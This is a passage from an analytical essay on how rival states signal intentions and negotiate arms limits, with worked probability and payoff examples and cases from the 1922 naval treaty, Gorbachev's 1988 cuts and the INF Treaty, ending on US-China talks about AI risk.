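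Even if rivals learned the truth about each other, they might still fail to reach a bargain. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states may be unable to commit to one. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Even though they understand each other's motives perfectly, neither can trust the other to keep a truce without a sheriff. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for AI far beyond human ability and considers the commitment problem more dangerous.

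### Putting a number on it

B can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to work out how much it should learn from what A says or does. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A seeks only security and otherwise believes A is expansionist, meaning that A wants to take B's land or dominate B. A's foreign minister then says that A fears a surprise attack. Either kind of government would say this, so B's belief should stay at 50 per cent.

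Then A pulls its bridging equipment, which an invading army would need to cross rivers, back from the border. B's analysts estimate that a security-seeking government would do this 70 per cent of the time and an expansionist one 20 per cent. To apply the rule, B multiplies its starting belief in each possibility by the matching estimate, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the security-seeker and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the expansionist. B then divides the first figure by the sum of the two. Its new belief that A seeks only security is 0.35/0.45, or about 78 per cent.

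| What B observes | Chance if A seeks only security | Chance if A is expansionist | B's belief that A seeks only security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says it is afraid | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A makes the concession | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| A declines to make it | 30% | 80% | 27% |
| A makes two such concessions, each independent evidence | 49% | 4% | 92% |

A's failure to act is also evidence, but B could easily make too much of it, because in this example three in ten security-seeking governments would have left the equipment where it was.

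Whether 78 per cent is enough depends on what B has to decide. In the missile example, a state that cared only about its own gains needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back, and one with a relative-gains weight (r) of 0.2 needed to be about 92 per cent sure. If B assumes that a security-seeking A would hold back and an expansionist A would not, one concession is enough when B cares only about its own gains, but B needs two when its r is 0.2.

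B's starting belief also matters. If B had thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that A sought security, the same concession would have raised that estimate to about 47 per cent. Two officials who start with different beliefs can therefore agree on what a withdrawal shows and still disagree about whether to trust A.

### What makes a signal costly

Fearon lists several ways to make an announcement believable, including building weapons, mobilising troops and staking a leader's reputation at home. These are good ways for a state to show that it will fight but poor ways to show that it doesn't want to, because the troops that prove its resolve also frighten its rival.

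The political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose books include *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), studied the opposite problem of how a state can show it is not a threat. He argued that states can overcome mistrust with costly signals, meaning acts that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take than one seeking only security. In his model, reassurance is possible if states that want cooperation will run greater risks to get it than states that would exploit it.

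A signal is costly in this sense only if it would hurt a hostile government more than a peaceful one, usually by taking away something needed for an attack. Spending a fortune on a peace conference does not qualify, because an expansionist A might spend just as much to put B off its guard.

Suppose that a security-seeking A loses 1 point for every hundred tanks it withdraws, because it becomes harder to defend. An expansionist A loses 2 points per hundred, because it also gives up some of its means of attack. If the withdrawal convinces B to send its own extra forces home, a security-seeking A gains 3 points. An expansionist A gains 4, because B is now an easier target.

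Withdrawing 100 tanks would then not distinguish the two kinds of government, since both would come out ahead. At 250 tanks, the security-seeker loses 2.5 points and gains 3, so it withdraws them. The expansionist would lose 5 and gain 4, so it keeps its tanks. At 400, neither would withdraw. Only a withdrawal of between 200 and 300 tanks distinguishes the two. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B will respond, the expected gains halve, and the range shrinks to between 100 and 150.

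There may be no such range. If fooling B were worth 6 points to an expansionist, it would give up as many tanks as a security-seeker would, and no withdrawal could reassure B. This is one way to understand a dispute, described by Yoder and Haynes (2020), between offensive realists and scholars who hold that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that is convincing but not too risky to send. "Always" seems too strong, given how easily the range disappears when the numbers change. Yoder and Haynes, who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note that there has been little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

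### Gorbachev's tanks

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. He said it would do so unilaterally, without waiting for the arms talks in Vienna (*U.N. Address*, excerpts, Los Angeles Times, 1988). He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe by 1991. In all, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

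The kind of forces Gorbachev chose to withdraw mattered more than their number. A commentary, *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika*, explained that the departing units included those trained to seize key points deep in NATO territory and to establish bridgeheads across western Europe's rivers. The Soviet government would have badly needed these units for an invasion but could defend itself without them.

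Western governments had reasons for some doubt. A British minister told Parliament that the cuts were welcome but would still leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, with about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from 3 times (Hansard, 1988). In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, asked whether the Soviets would destroy the tanks or merely park them farther back. Some officials in the incoming George H. W. Bush administration suspected a scheme to divide the United States from its allies, according to RRCHNM's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*.

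Another possibility was that Moscow made the cuts because it needed a rest. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, also in the Los Angeles Times, argued that Gorbachev had to present a more benign face to the West to reduce the economic pressure of the arms race. An expansionist government that was short of money might make such cuts too. If B's analysts raised their estimate of the chance that an expansionist would make the concession from 20 per cent to 50, the concession would raise their belief that the rival was not expansionist only from 50 per cent to 58. The sceptics could accept that the cuts were real and still argue that a hostile Soviet Union might have made them.

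The speech was also only a promise. *The World* (1988) reported that at the end of December a Soviet military spokesman said foreign observers and journalists could watch the troops leave, and American intelligence was soon tracking the withdrawals. Even so, the National Security Archive (2018) describes the Bush team as reluctant to meet Gorbachev even halfway.

Kydd argued that Gorbachev won American trust through sacrifices such as the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. This seems right about the whole sequence, though it is hard to say how much the troop cuts alone contributed. In 1989 Gorbachev let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in the army, and a Soviet leader who was playing for time would probably not have given up so much. These acts could not show what his successors would want. But a successor who wanted to threaten western Europe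 would have had to rebuild the tank divisions and find somewhere to put them, and NATO would have seen it happening.

### Whose interests?

The discussion so far has treated A as a single decision-maker with a single aim. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, suggested that anyone who uses "the state" to mean its top decision-makers should treat it as a plural, as in "the state, they". In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted superiority while Kennedy wanted a test ban, so a Soviet analyst asking what the United States wanted would have needed at least two answers.

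Putnam describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments and also with ministries, parties, firms and voters at home, and any agreement must be acceptable at both levels. He defines a country's win-set as the set of agreements that would win enough support at home. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Domestic approval need not come from a parliament or be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

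Putnam's main case is an economic summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan agreed to aim for 7 per cent growth, and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam found that each government contained a powerful minority that already wanted the policy but was losing the argument at home, even though each government seemed to be giving way to foreigners. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he privately favoured the stimulus. American negotiators occasionally invited other governments to press Washington harder on oil imports.

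Schmidt's public reluctance reflected the German finance ministry's view but not his own, so anyone who took it for Germany's interest would have misread him. The three governments were allies, and arms are harder to trade than fiscal policy. But the lesson also applies to rivals, because a demand that looks hopeless may have supporters inside the other government who can't say so in public.

Negotiators can also plausibly exaggerate their domestic political constraints. A small win-set helps in bargaining because a negotiator can say that he would love to accept an offer but could never get it approved at home. During the Panama Canal talks, American officials reminded the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to agree. Panama could at least estimate for itself how the senators would vote. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to make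 such a claim believable, which puts them at a disadvantage when it is true.

Leaders may also be honest about what they want and still fail to deliver it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and observes that the other side often can't tell it from deliberate cheating. In the border dispute, A's president might sincerely promise to keep tanks away from the frontier and then lose the argument to the army. B would see the tanks and conclude that the president had lied.

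Governments are not good at working out their rivals' interests. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in the other capitals, even though they met often and could read one another's newspapers. He cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found that top decision-makers disagreed among themselves in half the crises. The study also found that governments seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and did it badly when they tried.

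### When a position becomes an interest

A rival may also be unsure of its own interests, or may have turned a demand into one of them. *Interests vs positions* (Provis, 1996) argues that Fisher and Ury's distinction between the two is less clear than it looks. "Interest" can mean what would actually help a party or what the party believes would help. "Position" can mean what a party says in public or what it intends to do. An organisation may also have an interest in staying united, and if a particular demand unites it, holding to that demand serves that interest.

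Khrushchev's figure of three inspections began as a position, but once he had staked his standing on it, he had an interest in the number itself. Similarly, a government that has told its citizens for decades that a border is sacred has an interest in keeping that border, however little the land is worth.

Past decisions can also create interests that people don't recognize as interests. Reynolds (2012), in *On Commitments*, describes a university that saved money in the early years of computing by training people without technical backgrounds to write its software in simple, home-made systems. When better software became available outside, many departments objected to it, citing the effort of retraining, crowded machine rooms and the loss of a friendly workplace. They thought of these objections as common sense. An army that has built its training and careers around tanks may likewise not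 realize that its view of the threat partly reflects that investment.

Reynolds also draws on psychological research showing that people are poor at predicting what will make them happy, so even a sincere answer to "why do you want this?" can be wrong. A government may demand a border zone because it expects to feel safe with one, then get the zone and worry about missiles instead.

Provis concluded that concentrating on interests and ignoring positions can be counterproductive, which is a fair warning to mediators who dismiss every public demand. But the distinction is still useful if negotiators ask whether anything other than the demand would satisfy the party making it. Khrushchev, for example, wanted not to look foolish, and a new way of counting inspections might have let him accept more of them without seeming to retreat. If nothing else would satisfy the party, negotiators can treat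 the demand itself as the interest in those talks.

### Testing an answer with a proposal

Negotiators can make some use of what a rival says about its interests even if they don't believe it. When A says that it fears a surprise attack, B can draft an agreement that would remove that fear, for instance by letting A's officers watch B's military exercises. B does not have to decide beforehand whether A is telling the truth, as long as the offer would do B little harm if A were lying.

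A's reaction is then better evidence than its explanation. Suppose a government that really feared a surprise attack would accept the observers 80 per cent of the time, and one that wanted B's army untrained would accept 40 per cent of the time, since its officers could still learn from watching. If B initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A's fear is real, an acceptance raises that to about 67 per cent and a refusal lowers it to 25 per cent. The refusal is more informative because A has turned down what it said it wanted. If A gives a new reason for refusing, B can write another draft that addresses it.

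When Tsarapkin asked about procedure in the test-ban talks, Foster could have offered to accept three inspections on terms that kept the inspectors well away from Soviet missiles. If Moscow had refused, Washington would have learned that the dispute was not really about the number of inspections.

Lying can also hurt negotiators who are looking for trades. Putnam observes that hiding one's true limits can help in haggling but makes it harder to put together new packages, which require fairly accurate information about what each side's supporters care about. In the example of the two states with opposite priorities, each could earn 80 points by trading distance for frequency. If A pretends to care mostly about frequency, hoping B will offer more in return for a concession on it, B may conclude that there is nothing to trade and offer to split everything evenly, which would give A 50 points.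 Fearon also accepts that talk with no direct consequences for the speaker can matter in some kinds of bargaining, and he cites economists who showed how it can credibly signal a willingness to negotiate seriously.

A's refusal of a deal doesn't always show that the terms conflict with A's interests. A's army may have blocked a deal that A's president wanted. A's officials may also have disliked the draft because B wrote it, like the Americans who judged an arms proposal by whether they thought Gorbachev or Reagan had made it. Putnam adds that a negotiator may submit an agreement for approval at home to show that it will fail. Acceptance can also be misleading, since a government that wants time to arm may sign almost anything that doesn't slow its buildup. B can avoid some of these mistakes by changing one term at a time and seeing which change alters A's response.

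### What unofficial contacts can learn

Rivals also talk through people who hold no office, such as scholars, retired generals and company scientists, in what diplomats call track-two meetings. These people can discuss a possible compromise without committing anyone to it. They can often explain which ministry would object to a draft, or which phrase would cause trouble at home. Governments are bad at finding out such things about each other. A Chinese or American AI researcher can also say which checks on a model are technically possible, and colleagues from the other country can test much of that themselves.

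Participants in unofficial talks are much less reliable on what their governments ultimately want. Most have never seen the secret instructions on how far negotiators may go, and a retired official's knowledge goes out of date. Those who need their government's permission to attend may repeat its official position, or may sincerely pass on something that officials wanted the other side to hear. If a participant would describe the government's aims as peaceful whether or not they were, that description is no better evidence than the foreign minister's.

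Norman Cousins, the editor to whom Khrushchev complained about the three inspections, held no government post. Khrushchev gave him an account of how the number had become a matter of pride, which the formal talks had not made clear. But the story put pressure on Kennedy to accept three, so Khrushchev had a motive to tell it even if it was untrue, and Cousins couldn't ask Khrushchev's colleagues what had happened. Cousins could report what Khrushchev wanted Washington to believe, but officials there still had to find an offer that would show whether it was true.

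## How rivals have negotiated limits on their relative power

Some rivals negotiate directly over their relative power, so their interest in it is clear from their demands. In November 1921, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to negotiate the relative sizes of their navies, and they signed a treaty that lasted until 1936. In July 1982, an American and a Soviet diplomat walking in the Swiss mountains agreed on a package to limit the two sides' nuclear missiles in Europe, but both governments rejected it.

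### Ten to six or ten to seven

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference by proposing that everyone stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many of those they had. He wanted the remaining American, British and Japanese fleets to have a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the plan in principle but asked for 10:7 instead of 10:6.

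Each side had a standard of fairness that suited it. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram from Hughes published by the US State Department, quotes Japan's claim that its geographical position entitled it to slightly more than 60 per cent. Hughes answered that the ratio should follow existing strength, which by the American count was nearer 10:5. He argued that if each country asked for what it thought it needed, competitive building would resume. His standard was practical because tonnage, unlike need, can be counted. But it also favoured the United States, because the American count included the completed portion of unfinished ships, and the Americans had a great many of those.

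The difference between 10:6 and 10:7 mattered because Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would have to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, and at 10:6 it would be 1.67 times. Kato could therefore regard a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one as the smallest that made Japan safe. To an American admiral, the same fleet was large enough to stop the United States from defending the Philippines, which it had ruled since 1898.

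### Ships for bases

*Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record by Pell, reproduces minutes of a meeting on 2 December 1921 at which Kato explained his difficulty to Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour. Kato still thought Japan deserved 70 per cent. He wanted to know how, if he conceded 60, he could justify it at home, where he feared it would "rankle". Hughes's plan also required him to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just entered service. Kato then mentioned that news of American fortifications on Pacific islands always caused alarm in Japan. He said it would help him if the United States left Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii as they were, and that Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some other islands unfortified in return.

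A freeze on bases changed the effect of the ratio, because a fleet far from its dockyards loses ships to breakdowns and damage. Suppose that without bases west of Hawaii, only eight of every ten American ships could fight near Japan. At 10:6, the Americans would then have 8 ships to Japan's 6, or 1.33 times as many. At 10:7 with every ship available, they would have 1.43 times as many. By the planners' own rule, Japan would therefore be safer at 10:6 with no American bases west of Hawaii than at 10:7 with a fortified Guam.

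Hughes at first doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own possessions. He suggested instead that either country could build fortifications after giving notice, and the other could then cancel the naval agreement. He eventually said that the Americans might consider a freeze on fortifications, but only as part of a package that included the naval limits and a treaty on the Pacific islands.

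Hughes knew more about Kato's instructions than Kato realised, because a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley had broken Japan's diplomatic code. According to the US Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. On 28 November Tokyo had told Kato to try for 10:6.5 and, if he had to accept 10:6, to seek a guarantee that Pacific defences would at least stay as they were. An American who read these instructions could see that Japan would settle for 60 per cent and that its request about Pacific defences was serious.

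The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits codebreakers with helping the United States to out-negotiate Japan at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. Their work probably does explain why Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, refused to compromise on a 10:6.5 ratio of American to Japanese capital ships. They had decoded a telegram in which Tokyo allowed its chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, to accept 10:6 if necessary. But Hughes had proposed 10:6 before Tokyo sent the telegram, and Kato suggested the trade that made it acceptable, a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific.

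The five governments signed on 6 February 1922. The text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), sets these terms for the three largest navies:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships each could keep at first | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Eventual limit on capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
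| Where bases had to stay as they were | Most Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii | Hong Kong and Pacific islands east of 110° east | Formosa, the Pescadores, the Kuriles and other outlying islands |

The powers agreed not to start any new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan kept the *Mutsu*. To preserve the ratio, the Americans could finish two more battleships and the British could build two, while scrapping older ones. The line at 110° east left Britain free to build a naval base at Singapore, which lies just west of it.

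### Who gave up what

The governments shared an interest in avoiding the cost of a naval arms race. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* cites a telegram in which the British foreign secretary wrote that he feared a failed conference would force Britain into one. Kato also saw that accepting limits on Japan's fleet would shrink the American one, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

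The trade of ships for bases worked because the Americans gave up bases they were unlikely to build. According to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest, Hughes believed that Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. American officers still held much the same view in 1936, when Pell recorded a general calling the Philippines indefensible and an admiral remarking that the United States had held them for 38 years without fortifying them. The accompanying treaty on the Pacific islands also benefited the United States by ending the alliance between Britain and Japan, so American planners no longer had to consider fighting both fleets at once.

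The United States and Japan each wanted to be the stronger power in the western Pacific. The National Interest judges that the bargain made Japan dominant there. Norman Davis, an American diplomat, said in 1936 that his country had agreed "to surrender our position of superiority in the Pacific" in return for a pledge of political stability. The United States therefore gave up that superiority, at least for a time, because it cared more about other parts of the deal.

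### Japan leaves

The rivalry moved to ships that countries could still build under the treaty. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number. The US Navy points out that countries also had plenty of unused tonnage for aircraft carriers, while most of the battleship allowance was already full. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers further. The London treaty, printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936.

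Japanese admirals had insisted on 70 per cent in heavy cruisers to make up for the 60 per cent they resented in battleships. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted a compromise, and a nationalist shot him later that year. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, which ended the stability that Davis thought the United States had secured. Japan began demanding a fleet equal to the largest, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. The limits lapsed for everyone on 31 December 1936.

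The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks commentators who write as though hostile states would limit "the capabilities they deem critical" to their goals. The 1922 treaty is evidence against the sweeping claim that rivals never accept such limits, because admirals regarded the battleship as the decisive weapon and their governments still scrapped dozens of them. Japan's later withdrawal fits the think tank's complaint better. Its leaders left, openly and by the agreed procedure, once they wanted a position in Asia that the ratio denied them.

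### A walk in the woods

By 1982 the Soviet Union had aimed roughly 200 SS-20 launchers at western Europe. The SS-20 was a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads. NATO planned to respond by deploying 108 American Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe from late 1983. The Pershing could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, while a cruise missile, flying at about the speed of an airliner, would take hours. Moscow's position was that there should be no new American missiles. Under its "zero option", Washington would cancel the deployment only if the Soviet Union scrapped every SS-20 and its older intermediate-range missiles.

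The chief negotiators in Geneva were Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky. On 16 July 1982 they drove into the Jura mountains, went for a walk, and worked through a package that Nitze had drafted without authority from Washington.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers in Europe | 75, with four cruise missiles each | 75, with one three-warhead SS-20 each |
| Warheads on those launchers | 300 | 225 |
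| Fast missiles in Europe | No Pershing IIs | The 75 SS-20s |
| SS-20 launchers in Soviet Asia | | 90 |
| Medium-range nuclear aircraft in Europe | 150 | 150 |

Under this proposal, each side would make concessions to get what mattered more to it. The Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s facing Europe by more than half, accept some American missiles and stop asking to count British and French ones. In return, the United States would not deploy the Pershing, the weapon the Soviet Union feared most because it might destroy Soviet command posts before anyone could react. The United States would have more warheads in Europe than the Soviet Union had on its SS-20s there, but only on slow missiles of little use for a surprise attack.

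The American and Soviet governments both rejected Nitze's package in September. The Defense Department opposed it, and Reagan would not give up America's fast missiles while the Soviet Union kept some of its own. Moscow still refused to accept any new American missiles and may have hoped that protests in western Europe would stop the deployment without any Soviet concession. Each government believed that its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) was better than the package. The protests did not stop the deployment. The West German parliament approved it in November 1983, the first missiles arrived, and the Soviet delegation left the talks.

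### From 75 to zero

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so the final terms went beyond Washington's original position and differed greatly from the 1982 package. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow had dropped its demand to count British and French weapons, but it secured the removal of the Pershing missiles, which had been deployed in West Germany by then.

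The two governments also had to agree on inspections, because satellites could lose track of mobile missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how they managed this. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans proposed inspecting only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

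Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. They concluded that their generals opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly weaken them. Khrushchev had more to lose from inspections during the test-ban talks, because his secrecy hid a shortage of missiles.

The change of leader may also have mattered because it created uncertainty. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from domestic upheavals, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Better inspections removed an obstacle to the treaty but don't explain why Gorbachev agreed to destroy twice as many missiles as Reagan. Gorbachev also wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race and improve relations with the West. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States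 withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### Why such treaties are rare

Arming is expensive, so two states should usually be able to save money by agreeing on the balance of power that an arms race would produce, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think each state's fear that the other will cheat in secret only partly explains this, because a state that means to comply could prove it by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that states refuse because inspectors who can see everything relevant to the treaty also see things that would help an enemy.

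In their model, state A watches state B, which might secretly develop a new weapon. Leaving out the discounting of later gains, an agreement can deter B from cheating if:

(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that B's secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects the programme if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, G is what the new weapon would gain B, and k is what the programme would cost. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

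Suppose that λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon would gain B 30, the agreement holds as long as A has at least a 37.5 per cent chance of detecting the programme. If the weapon would gain B 45, A needs at least a 75 per cent chance. Suppose that A's spies and satellites alone give it a 50 per cent chance. That is enough in the first case, but the second requires inspectors as well. Suppose also that inspections that raise A's chance above 60 per cent would reveal so much about B's defences that A would rather attack than keep the agreement. B will then never allow the 75 per cent that A requires, so the two cannot agree on any level of inspection.

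The Washington treaty needed no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and the work is hard to hide. Governments failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft between the wars. A factory could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so only intrusive inspections would have revealed a violation. Britain opposed these partly because they would have exposed how few munitions it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". French leaders who saw this shortage might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them. The Americans similarly worried that inspectors would tell Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

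Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors to some sites before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. But the security office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The United States took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if inspections had not endangered the regime. That is hard to know, because the United States wanted to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to invade.

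They report that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem arose in very large arms races, but not that it caused 40 per cent of the spending. Their theory explains why the naval powers limited battleships rather than aircraft, but not why Japan left the agreement, which they attribute to political change in Japan.

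### A long future and a long wait

Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that before two states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose among many possible ones, and they disagree about which is best. Liberal institutionalists had argued that the prospect of future dealings discourages cheating. Fearon agrees, but adds that better terms are worth more when an agreement is expected to last, so each side has a reason to hold out for them.

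In his model there are two possible agreements, one better for each state, and each state waits for the other to give in. One of his examples is equivalent to the winner gaining 6 points a year compared with having no agreement, and the loser gaining 5. The discount rate is how much less a state values a point next year than one now. The longest expected wait the model allows is the difference between the winner's and the loser's gains, divided by the product of the discount rate and the sum of what each state would gain as the loser. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is (6 − 5)/(0.1 × (5 + 5)), or one year.

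| Discount rate | Expected wait | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

The most patient governments, which would be best at keeping an agreement, can therefore take the longest to reach one. Fearon acknowledges that agreement can come sooner in the same model, and that real negotiators can also look for a compromise between the two agreements. He offers cases that fit the theory but no systematic test.

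In 1955, early in the Cold War, American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States "its maximum bargaining power", which it should not give up without getting enough in return. He knew the arms race was costly, but he expected the Soviet Union to give in first.

Coe and Vaynman disagree with Fearon about the main obstacle to Cold War arms control. Coe and Vaynman find the problem of inspections in nearly every negotiation. Fearon thinks the dispute over terms mattered more in the 1950s, but he warns that records of negotiations may be misleading because governments seldom begin serious talks if they think they could not stop cheating. The talks that historians can study are therefore mostly ones in which cheating was manageable.

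The missile talks support both sides of the debate, because the two governments disagreed about both missile limits and inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of the first round to inspections, but when Reagan and the Soviet leadership rejected Nitze's package in 1982, they objected to which missiles each side would have. By late 1987 the two governments had agreed on missile limits and were still arguing about inspections. An agreement has to resolve both, and Coe and Vaynman's model largely assumes away the dispute over limits by letting one side make a single offer that the other must accept or refuse.

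### Five devices and their costs

Negotiators have reached agreements even when they could not make the two sides' opposed interests compatible. The most direct method is to fix a ratio between the two sides' forces, which lets both save money. Fleets of 100 and 60 ships, for example, can shrink to 50 and 30 without changing their relative strength. Because neither side gains on the other, a ratio also addresses the worry about relative gains, at least for the weapons it covers.

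But a ratio puts one country's inferiority in writing. France, which had accepted a third of the American tonnage, declared when it ratified the treaty that the figures did not reflect the importance of its maritime interests. Lopsided agreements are also harder to enforce, because the side with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating. Fearon's condition for enforcement can illustrate this with two equally strong states, a 10 per cent discount rate and invented payoffs. The states share 1 point a year from an agreement, a state that cheats secretly gets 5 points a year until the other notices, and each loses 1 point a year once the agreement collapses. If they share the benefit equally, the agreement survives as long as each would notice cheating within about 2.9 years. If one gets only a fifth of the benefit, the other must notice within about 2.2 years. A weaker state will accept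 a smaller share because it would suffer more without an agreement, as Japan would have in 1922. When it grows stronger, or thinks it has, it has less reason to keep accepting that share.

Negotiators can instead ask for equal burdens, but "equal" has several meanings. Suppose one navy has 10 battleships and the other has 6. If each scraps 3, the larger navy goes from 1.67 times the size of the smaller to 2.33 times. If each scraps half, the ratio stays the same. If both must come down to 3, the larger navy loses 7 ships and the smaller loses 3. The INF Treaty took the last approach with a limit of zero, which is why the Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles than the United States. Each government will favour the meaning that suits it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued advantage as well as disarmament and stability when it negotiated the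 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Compensation on another issue, such as the freeze on bases that Japan obtained, lets a state accept an unequal limit without being less safe. But it also links the issues, so if one part of the bargain fails, the rest may fail too. In 1936 Britain wanted to renew the freeze on bases separately, but Davis and his colleagues refused because Japan had already abandoned the naval limits. A concession that does little harm when a government makes it can also do serious harm later. Guam and the Philippines were still poorly defended in December 1941, and Japan captured both within six months.

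Expiry dates make an unfavourable agreement easier to accept, since a government that dislikes its share can try again later. In Fearon's model, shorter agreements also give states less reason to hold out. A deadline for the talks themselves can help for a similar reason. Fearon notes that the main concessions in the Kennedy Round of trade talks came just before the American negotiators' authority ran out in 1967. But an expiry date also lets both sides prepare for the end of the limits. Before the naval limits expired, Japanese designers were working on the largest battleships ever built. The parties may also fail to agree on a replacement in time. The United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for five years just before it was due to expire in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The treaty did not allow a second extension.

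Rivals who cannot limit their overall strength can sometimes still limit its most dangerous uses. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, without limiting how many either could have. Such rules need little inspection, because the crews involved can see violations. But they do not restrain the arms race, and a government can break a rule about use much faster than it can rebuild a scrapped fleet. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries keep stocks of it. Italy ratified the protocol in 1928 but used gas in Ethiopia after invading in 1935.

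## What the United States and China have said and agreed on AI risk

The United States and China have discussed sharing information about AI's risks, warning each other of accidents and keeping people in charge of some military decisions. They have not tried to agree on a ratio or a ceiling for AI, as the naval powers did for battleships. Often only one government has described what the talks produced, so it matters whether both have published a commitment in matching words or one official has reported it. An official's stated reason for a position is separate from the commitment itself, since Washington and Beijing can accept the same sentence for different reasons.

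### Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their governments described the agreement differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that the White House said the leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". Beijing only listed AI alongside counter-narcotics and other subjects on which the two governments should cooperate.

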